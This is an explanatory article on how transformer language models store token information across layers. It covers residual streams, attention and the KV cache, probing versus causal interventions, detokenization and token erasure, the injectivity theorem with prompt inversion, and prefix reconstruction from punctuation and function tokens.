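# How transformers store token information across their layers: geometry, punctuation and decoding

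## What a transformer holds for each token at each layer

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of items through a stack of layers and can use information from other items in the sequence when processing each one. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, and their items are tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer updates it. The vector that leaves a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. When the model predicts the next word, it can use the earlier text only through these hidden states.

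Researchers therefore ask what each hidden state contains. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that articles and punctuation marks carry a surprising amount of context, even though a comma means almost nothing by itself. Whether the model needs the context in a comma's vector is a separate question.

### From text to vectors and back

The prompt "Dave is nice. Fiona is grey. Is Dave nice?" uses two statements from an example in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* by Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025). If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompt has twelve tokens, though real tokenizers may split "Fiona" in two, and many attach the space before a word to the word. The tokenizer replaces each token with an integer, its number in a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding matrix supplies one vector for each integer. Both full stops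 have the same integer, so they start with the same vector, except that some models, such as GPT-2, also add a component for position at this stage. Neither full stop's vector contains information about Dave or Fiona yet.

Each layer then adds two things to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give an update that comes, for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, to

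$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

Here $h_t^{\ell-1}$ is the old hidden state, $a_t^{\ell}$ is the attention output, and $m_t^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward block (or MLP), a small network that takes $h_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell}$ as its input. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, because most of it folds into the neighbouring weights. Starting from the embedding $h_t^0$ and applying the rule layer after layer gives

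$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_t^{k} + m_t^{k} \right)$$

A hidden state is thus the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some attention heads and feed-forward neurons do this. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Token embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of these dimensions, leaving the rest for other information. Elhage and colleagues believe that models often use part of this space to store information about other tokens.

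The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers, so for this prompt it computes 144 hidden states in addition to the twelve embeddings. The twelve states at each layer form a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. The shape of such clouds varies with depth, including their intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the points spread locally.

After the last layer, the model multiplies each hidden state by a fixed unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as encoding little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer and a prediction of the next token at the last. At the question mark, that prediction is the answer, perhaps "Yes". The model also makes a prediction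 at every other position. At the full stop after "nice", for example, it assigns probabilities to the tokens that might start the next sentence.

The token that in fact comes next there is "Fiona". Surprisal measures how badly the model did:

$$s_{t+1} = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

If the model gave "Fiona" a probability of one in a thousand, the surprisal would be about 6.9, using natural logarithms. For a probability of one in two, it would be about 0.7.

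Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It would therefore make the same prediction at both full stops. Better predictions require moving information from one token to another.

### Attention and the stored keys and values

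The feed-forward block works on each token in isolation. Self-attention, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out, is the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the hidden state that enters the layer by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every token:

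$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V h_t$$

It then compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at positions up to $t$, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. One more matrix maps $o_t$ back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result there. Queries and keys settle which tokens a head draws on, while values settle what it copies from them.

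The restriction $j \le t$ is the causal mask. At the full stop after "nice", the sum runs over "Dave", "is", "nice" and the full stop itself. Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.7 on "nice" and 0.2 on "Dave". The full stop's residual stream then receives a blend of both, which the feed-forward block can turn into something closer to a statement. "Fiona" and the question come later, so they can't affect it. The hidden states of the first eight tokens are the same whatever the prompt goes on to ask, so the encoding of Dave's niceness has to suit questions that the model has not yet processed.

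A model generates text one token at a time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that computing $o_t$ requires only the current token's query, but the keys and values of every token so far. Software therefore keeps the old keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache at every layer. In decoding, each new token appends its own key and value. After prefill, the cache is in effect a representation of the text, as *Cartridges* (2025) puts it, and its size grows in proportion to the text's length. Some recent designs shrink the cache by letting heads share keys and values, or by storing one compressed vector per token and rebuilding the keys and values from it.

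Later tokens thus receive only what the key and value matrices pass on from an earlier hidden state. Each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden states that enter it, so the last layer's output at one token reaches no other token. If a decoder recovers "Dave is nice" from the last hidden state of the full stop, that copy cannot have helped the model answer the question, though copies in earlier layers may have.

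The model has to produce its answer at the question mark. Attention heads there can read the hidden state of "nice", which may already include "Dave" because "Dave" comes before it. They can also read the statement from the full stop, but this route takes at least two layers, one to gather the statement there and one to read it. Elhage and colleagues found a similar requirement for induction heads, which complete a repeated pattern by copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. These heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. Both routes can be open at once, because copying the content to the full stop does not erase it at "nice", so the same fact may be stored in two or more places.

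### Why a full stop would hold anything for later

At the full stop after "nice", the model has to predict how the next sentence begins, and Dave's character is of little help with that. Training still encourages the model to store information about his character there, because the training loss adds up the surprisal at every position. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) write out the gradient of this sum, the signal that adjusts the weights. Because later tokens attend to earlier ones, the gradient contains terms for how the computation at one position affects the loss at later positions. A hidden state therefore contributes to the prediction at its own position and to predictions at later positions that attend to it.

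A transformer may compute something at one token only because it will help at later tokens, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Alternatively, features useful for the immediate prediction may happen to be useful later too, which they call breadcrumbs. To distinguish the two, they trained a model "myopically", blocking the gradient from each loss to the hidden states of earlier positions. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture and sequences of 64 tokens, average surprisal was 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. It was 5.33 for a baseline that set the keys and values of all earlier tokens to zero. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 1 in 27, 1 in 30 and 1 in 200 for the right token. Myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context, so breadcrumbs accounted for most of that benefit in this model.

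Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap. Their very small models, trained on simple children's stories, reached 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Part of the difference may come from the method. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the matrices that compute keys and values from earlier hidden states, whereas Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient after the keys and values, so those matrices learned nothing from how later tokens used them. The texts and model sizes also differ.

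Even in the story models, probes (small classifiers that try to recover a property from hidden states) found parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with and without pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more for a token's position within the whole story. Rofin and colleagues also identify another source of apparently useless content, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one token also runs at tokens where it is not. Circuit sharing alone could cause a full stop to pick up the subject and adjective of its sentence.

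Larger models seem to pre-cache more. Wu and colleagues continued training the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the performance lost to myopia grew with model size. Rofin and colleagues removed single features in Gemma 2 2B and compared how much this disturbed later predictions with how much it disturbed the next one. Features at either extreme of this comparison tended to concern code and other formal text. When they boosted the features with the most delayed influence, the model wrote more code and punctuation. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the balance in the largest models is unknown.

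### Three senses of "stores"

Suppose someone claims that the full stop after "nice" stores the fact that Dave is nice. This could mean three things, each needing a different kind of test: that a trained decoder can recover the fact from the full stop's hidden state, that the fact shows up in a readout, or that the model uses the fact at that position.

Probes measure how well information can be recovered from a hidden state. For example, a researcher collects the hidden states of full stops from thousands of sentences, labels each state with the adjective before the full stop, fits a classifier to most of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes $g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy can mislead, because a flexible probe may compute the label itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes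 that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between hidden state and concept, so it detects any trace of the concept, even one the model can't use. The usual safeguard, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding about articles and commas concerns what can be recovered from their hidden states.

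A readout uses a lens instead of a classifier trained on adjectives. The lens applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate hidden state and lists the highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. Some versions first correct for depth. If "nice" ranks near the top at the full stop, the readout has recovered the information. If it doesn't, the hidden state may still contain the information in a form the lens does not translate.

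Showing that a model uses the information in a hidden state requires an intervention. Chauhan and colleagues use two kinds. Zeroing replaces a hidden state with zeros to test whether the answer gets worse, and the reverse version zeroes everything else to test whether the remaining state is enough. An interchange intervention replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt. For example, one could run "Dave is rude." through the model, insert the full stop's state into the run on the original prompt, and see whether the answer changes from yes to no.

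A tiny network from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows clearly why a successful probe cannot replace an intervention. The network takes three numbers and computes three internal values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number by itself. It outputs the sum of all three. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the 5 and the 4 without error, yet replacing both with zeros leaves the output at 9. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes the problem to researchers fitting the probe after the model is trained, so nothing connects the probe's success to what the model does with the same information.

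The mismatch also occurs in trained transformers, in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a twelve-layer vision transformer that counts shapes in an image and gives its answer from a separate summary token. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens' hidden states between images had no effect. At the very last layer the architecture guarantees this, for the same reason as with the full stop above. In the middle layers the probes did poorly, yet moving one shape's hidden state from a two-shape image into a one-shape image switched the answer from 1 to 2. Because this is a toy model whose inputs are not text, the result shows that such mismatches occur, but not how common they are in language models.

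*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe, or the same number chosen at random. A probe's direction can therefore mix information that affects the model's output with information that doesn't.

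Interventions can also mislead, as the duplicate copies in the Dave prompt show. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove that the removed information was unused, since a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. If zeroing the full stop leaves the answer at "Yes", the question mark may have taken information from the word "nice" all along, or only once the full stop was zeroed. Zeroing "nice" and the full stop separately, then together, would at least show whether one copy can substitute for the other.

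## How pieces of a word are merged at its last token

Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones, often in odd places. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7B splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". No single piece means north or east, so the model has to identify the word from the combination. Because of the causal mask, "astern" is the only one of the four tokens whose hidden state can depend on all four. Multi-word names pose the same problem. "Space" might begin Space Needle, Space Station or Space Jam, and often only the next token shows which.

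Researchers call the merging of a word's pieces detokenization. It is the smallest case of one token holding information about others, and it is easier to study than the full stop after "nice" because the right answer is a single word.

### Reading the word from its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They gave the model each split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in its source text. At every layer, they compared the last piece's hidden state with the input embeddings of all vocabulary tokens and counted a success if the closest embedding was the original word's. They used input embeddings because the unembedding, which lenses normally apply, tends to produce the next word instead of the current one.

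The success rate began to rise after layer 4, peaked at more than 80% around layer 15 of 32, and then fell, possibly because the hidden state was turning into a prediction of the next token. The readout succeeded in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. Kaplan and colleagues also tested typos, which they made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or adding one. The success rate followed a similar but lower curve. The last piece matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% of words matched in at least one layer.

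Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model continue. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the last piece's hidden state in place of the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the original pieces in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with every layer's state. Kaplan and colleagues suggest the model may have no unified representation of those words, though a failed readout can't establish that.

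To check whether the model was merely responding to familiar combinations of pieces, researchers made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each hidden state by the most similar labelled examples. It distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13 when it used the last piece. With the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy was only 61%, not far above chance, which suggests that the distinction emerges mostly once the word is complete.

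### Attention carries a signal and the feed-forward block combines it

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers the pieces and that the feed-forward blocks then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon". In two-token words, the second token attended to the first much more in the earliest layers than whole words attended to the token before them, and less in later layers. The full word could also be decoded from the feed-forward outputs a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state.

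To test this explanation, the researchers split derived words into root and suffix, such as "eat" and "ing". They then removed the feed-forward outputs that carried the full word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The readout's success rate fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random changed it little.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two components more cleanly. They measured success by how similar the hidden state at the last piece of a split word is, near the end of the network, to the hidden state for the same word as a single token. They then paired splits that share a piece but differ in success. For example, Llama-2-7B assembles "poor" well from "po" and "or" but "error" badly from "err" and "or". The two runs start with the same embedding at the second piece, so any difference there must come through attention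 from the first piece.

Replacing the attention output at that position in layer 1 of the "error" run with the output from the "poor" run moved the final state towards "poor". (Busigin and Pinter count from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.) Over 6,409 such pairs, the replacement closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, more than at any other layer. The effect was about eight times weaker for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so layer 1 does much more for split words than its usual copying between neighbouring tokens.

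When the two words instead share their first piece, as in "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od", swapping the attention output closed 1% of the gap and swapping the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention thus delivers a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the piece already there. The signal is small, and the three heads that produce most of it write vectors that point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word (mean cosine similarity 0.053, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle).

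Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the feed-forward block looks the word up in a table. When they scaled its layer-1 output from zero to full strength, the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they scaled the output after the block had computed it. A vector fetched whole from a table would also produce a smooth rise if scaled this way. Scaling the attention signal that enters the block would be a more direct test. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to a word, so the two accounts are closer than the word "lexicon" suggests.

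The results differ more in timing. By layer 2, the last piece's hidden state holds enough information to close 80% of the gap for two-piece words, yet Kaplan and colleagues could read artificially split words with high accuracy only from about layer 8. Transplanting a hidden state shows whether later layers can build the word from it, whereas the lens succeeds only once the state resembles that word's input embedding. The model can therefore have the information available well before the lens can read it.

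Words of six pieces reach the 80% mark by layer 6. Each middle piece passes on information from the first piece during a window of two or three layers. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle pieces of five-piece words together, the damage was 1.6 times the total from corrupting them one at a time, so the pieces partly compensate for one another.

They found the same division of labour in twelve models released between 2019 and 2024, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, took one to five layers to merge two-piece words, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten. The method compares each split word with a single-token version of the same word, so it leaves out rare words and most unusual names, for which merging probably matters most.

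### Whether the model uses the assembled word

When a model fails to merge the pieces of a word, its predictions change. If "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicts much the same continuations as for the whole word, such as "technology". If it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were starting "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the best similarity scores, and 24% of the time among the worst fifth.

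Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the merged word by asking it about capital cities, with the country's name split in two. The model answered 88% of the questions correctly. Removing the feed-forward outputs that carried the country's name reduced its accuracy to 41%, while removing random feed-forward outputs reduced it to 74%.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case by feeding in text one character at a time. At each layer they counted how many of the original tokens appeared among the five closest matches to any of the hidden states. The table gives the best layer's result next to accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

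| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Original tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Qwen lost little accuracy even though the lens recovered only about half of its words, while Llama lost a lot despite a higher recovery rate. The recovery rate is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy different models lose.

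Yang and colleagues took the hidden states of a word's characters and subtracted the component along that word's direction, at every layer from a chosen one onward. Starting in the early layers reduced accuracy substantially, but starting late had little effect. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were readable in the early layers, yet removing those reduced accuracy far more than removing the larger number readable later. Starting early also means removing the component at more layers, which may explain some of the drop. Still, the weak effect of late removal suggests that the model had already used the word by then and that the later copies were mostly unnecessary.

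### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the last piece of a word, once it represents the whole word, also keeps a record of the pieces. They trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each probe took the hidden state of one token at one layer and predicted the identity of that token, one of the three before it, or the next one. They trained the probes on ordinary text and tested them on factual prompts about subjects such as *Star Wars*.

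The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject's name. At "Wars", for example, they could not reliably identify the preceding token, "Star", or even "Wars" itself. The same drop occurred at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, but not at other tokens, including earlier parts of the subjects' names. Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure and interpret it as a sign of a process that turns groups of tokens into units of meaning.

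They then used the drop to search for such units. For a sequence running from token $p$ to token $q$, with length $n = q - p + 1$, the erasure score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \bigl[\, w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2) \,\bigr]}{2n+1}$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the fall, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that the probe at token $t$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$. The weight $w(t,i)$ is $+1$ if that token lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it comes before the start. For "Cal", "g", "ary", the score averages seven terms. One is the fall for the last piece's own identity. Three are falls for other pieces of the word, which are added, and three are falls for tokens before "Cal", which are subtracted. The shorter sequence "g", "ary" is penalized because the probability of "Cal", which now lies outside the sequence, also falls at both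 of its tokens.

Feucht and colleagues cut documents into the highest-scoring sequences and collected those that recurred into what they call the model's implicit vocabulary. From 500 Wikipedia articles they obtained about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. However, these covered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or names, and many of the rest were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". Llama-3-8B's tokenizer has four times as many entries as Llama-2-7B's, so fewer words need assembling, which may explain the difference. On another set of texts, a row of 72 equals signs ranked fourth for Llama-2-7B. There is no correct list of a model's units, so it is unclear which odd entries result from the scoring method rather than the model.

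### Gone or re-encoded

A linear probe can fail to recover the earlier pieces of a word even when the information is still present, so "erased" may be misleading. The probe applies one fixed map to every hidden state. If the last piece of "Calgary" stores the city as a unit, the model could still work out the spelling from it, but the probe will not detect a separate trace of "Cal".

The Patchscopes result favours this explanation. It comes from the same model, Llama-2-7B, at layers 5 to 7, which are within the range over which the erasure score measures the loss. If the model can write out all the pieces of a word from the hidden state at its last token, that state still determines them. It may do so indirectly, just as a person who knows which city is meant can spell its name.

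A test on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, separates information about who a name refers to from information about which tokens the text used. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model repeat a name from the prompt, for example to answer a question about what a friend is called. They blocked attention to the name from all the tokens between it and the answer, but let the answer position attend to the name directly. In almost half of the cases, the model then gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". Wrong names and answers without a name were also common in two of the five prompt templates, where the block had weakened the answer position's own attention to the name. Restoring that attention fixed almost all of these failures.

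Qwen3-8B thus seems to use partly different computations for a name's identity and its exact wording. When He and colleagues let the tokens in between attend to the name only in layers 5 and 6, much of the exact copying returned in the two templates where they tried this. The names had one or two tokens, and the study did not repeat the probes for erasure. Whether the early drop at word endings occurs in newer models remains to be tested.

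### The injectivity theorem

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that anything about the text is erased in the strict sense. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Many parts of a transformer are not injective when taken alone. Layer normalisation, for instance, maps a vector and a rescaled copy of it to nearly the same result. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, nevertheless proved that the map from a whole prompt to its last token's final hidden state is almost surely injective. Write $r(s;\theta_T)$ for that hidden state, given prompt $s$ and the model's weights $\theta_T$ after $T$ training steps. Then, with probability one over the random starting weights,

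$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to a fixed maximum length. The theorem requires a finite vocabulary, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The model's components must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common GELU activation satisfies and ReLU, with its kink at zero, does not.

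In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in that set. They find weights for which the distance is positive, so it isn't zero everywhere. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their measure-zero sets also has measure zero. Finally, they show that a training step can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't collapse a region with volume into a set of measure zero.

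Someone could still build a model with collisions by hand, such as by giving two vocabulary tokens identical embeddings. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the analysis to every layer and notes that the proof doesn't cover the common practices of clipping gradients and training at low precision, so models trained in these ways have to be tested experimentally. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in models that included Gemma 3, from 2025. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. Von Strauss found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in deeper layers, and the pairs hardest to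 tell apart moved closer together as prompts grew longer.

### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues also built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states of all its positions at one layer. For "Dave is nice.", it tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until the model produces the observed first state, which identifies "Dave". It then keeps "Dave" fixed and searches for the second token in the same way. Each position needs at most one trial per vocabulary token, and SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also recovered 50 shorter prompts without error from each of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with weights compressed to 4 bits.

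SIPIT recovers a sentence from the hidden states of all its tokens, not from a single vector. It has already found the earlier tokens when it searches for the next. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to use this to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls a model invertible if someone can find an inversion function in practice.

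Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This favours re-encoding as the explanation for token erasure, as long as the remaining differences are large enough to survive rounding. But it doesn't show that the model uses the information that remains. The theorem holds even for random weights before training, so it can't show that training made a token store its context. SIPIT can also run the model thousands of times to interpret a tiny difference, while a later layer has only a few matrix multiplications. Finally, the theorem says that whichever token comes last identifies all the text before it, whether that token is a noun, an article or a comma. It therefore can't explain why a trained decoder rebuilds that text more easily from some tokens than from others.

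## Rebuilding the preceding text from a single token

Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a decoder to write out all the text before a token, using only that token's hidden states. It reconstructed the text best from articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, and worst from nouns and adjectives. This ranking held across several model families, but quite different mechanisms could produce it.

### The experiment

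Take the comma in "When the rain stopped, Fiona went out." The model processes the text as usual, and the researchers collect the comma's hidden states from all layers. A linear pooling layer combines them into one vector, which then passes through a small two-layer network:

$$e_i = g\bigl(f([h_i^1, h_i^2, \ldots, h_i^L])\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the pooling layer, $g$ is the two-layer network and $L$ is the number of layers. A trainable copy of the original model receives $e_i$ as input and tries to generate the prefix, "When the rain stopped". Training on random text fragments adjusts the pooling layer and the copy so that the true prefix gets as high a probability as possible. The prefix-reconstruction loss for token $i$ is

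$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

Razzhigaev and colleagues call this the contextualization score, although a lower score means that the decoder recovers more context.

As an invented example, suppose a comma and a noun each follow 20 tokens of text, and the decoder's total loss in rebuilding those tokens is 40 from the comma's vector and 60 from the noun's. The average loss per token is then 2 for the comma and 3 for the noun. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so it is about 7.4 for the comma and 20.1 for the noun. The decoder's uncertainty about each token is therefore equivalent to a choice among about 7 equally likely candidates with the comma's vector and about 20 with the noun's.

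Razzhigaev and colleagues ran random fragments of Wikipedia articles through models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families and grouped the losses by part of speech. Determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and punctuation marks had the lowest average loss in all the models, while nouns were always among those with the highest. The researchers suggest that language models may use these minor tokens as "aggregators of memory or overall meaning". They also deleted such tokens from prompts and related the loss to how linearly hidden states change between layers.

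### What else affects the loss

The decoder is itself a language model, and it generates the prefix one token at a time. The loss is therefore a sum:

$$C_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \log P(w_j \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1}, e_i)$$

Every term depends on the earlier tokens of the prefix as well as on $e_i$. After "When the rain", the decoder might predict "stopped" even without information from the comma. Measuring what the hidden states contribute would require comparing the loss with that of a decoder given no vector, or a vector from an unrelated text. If such a decoder averaged 3.2 per token in the invented example, the comma would lower the loss by 1.2 per token and the noun by only 0.2. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report a baseline of this kind. Within one model, all tokens share the same decoder, so the ranking can still be informative. Comparing the losses of two models would be riskier,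 because a better model also supplies a better decoder.

Because the loss is a sum, it grows with the length of the prefix. A noun after ten tokens, with a loss of 3 per token, would have a total loss of 30 and appear to do better than the comma, whose total is 40. Razzhigaev and colleagues also describe their measure as a cross-entropy and a perplexity, which normally average over tokens, but they do not state whether they divided $C_i$ by the number of tokens. They also do not report a control for the token's position in the text.

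Prefix length probably doesn't explain the whole gap between articles and nouns, since both should occur at similar positions in random fragments. Full stops tend to come later than other tokens in a short fragment, so the decoder has more text to rebuild from them. If the scores are sums, the extra text raises the loss for full stops, and their low loss would be more impressive. If the scores are averages, the extra text could lower the loss, because the opening words of a text are the hardest to guess and have less weight in a long prefix. Comparing each article with the noun right after it, and scoring the decoder on the same preceding words for both, would control for length.

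Frequency could matter more, because a decoder trained on ordinary text sees far more hidden states for "the" than for any single noun. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, found that 122 tokens, mostly function words and punctuation marks, make up 40% of a large training corpus. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained their decoder on simple children's stories, textbook-like material and code, then tested it on Wikipedia. Commas are common in all of these, but many Wikipedia nouns and names would be rare in the training texts. The decoder might do badly on them because it never learned to interpret their hidden states, even if these contain just as much context. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder's design and training data may influence the results.

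Some of the gap may also come from the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues found at the end of multi-token words and names, many of which are nouns. If the decoder, like their linear probes, recovers these tokens poorly, nouns would have a higher loss even if the information remains in another form.

Pooling over layers also hides which layers hold the context, and later tokens couldn't use context found only in the last layer. Depth does seem to affect reconstruction, since Wan and colleagues (2024), cited by Razzhigaev and colleagues, reconstructed text more effectively from shallow layers than from deep ones. Training a separate decoder for each layer would show at what depth a comma's advantage arises. Splitting the loss by distance from the token would also help, because a token that preserves the last five words could have the same total loss as one that preserves the gist of a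 paragraph.

### The function token hypothesis

After "The surgeon picked up the", the next word depends on the whole scene, so the hidden state at the final "the" has to combine a good deal of context. After "scalpel", the model can predict "and" or a full stop more easily. Articles and prepositions may do well in the reconstruction experiment simply because the words that follow them tend to be hard to predict.

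Zhang and colleagues' function token hypothesis centers on a similar idea. They propose that function tokens activate whichever sparse-autoencoder features from the context best predict the next token. During training, they propose, predicting the content tokens that follow function tokens drives a model to form new features.

To study training, they built two models on the design of Llama-3.1-8B and trained each on 627 billion tokens. One had the usual 32 layers and 8 billion parameters, and the other had only 2 layers and 1.5 billion. The table gives the average surprisal of the next token for each combination of current and next token.

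| Current token → next token | 1.5B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 |
| Content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 |
| Function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 |

The larger model's perplexity is about 72 on content tokens that follow function tokens, and about 5 on function tokens that follow content tokens. Both models learned to predict function tokens early in training. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the only tokens they predicted at 3,000 steps were function tokens such as "the" and "a".

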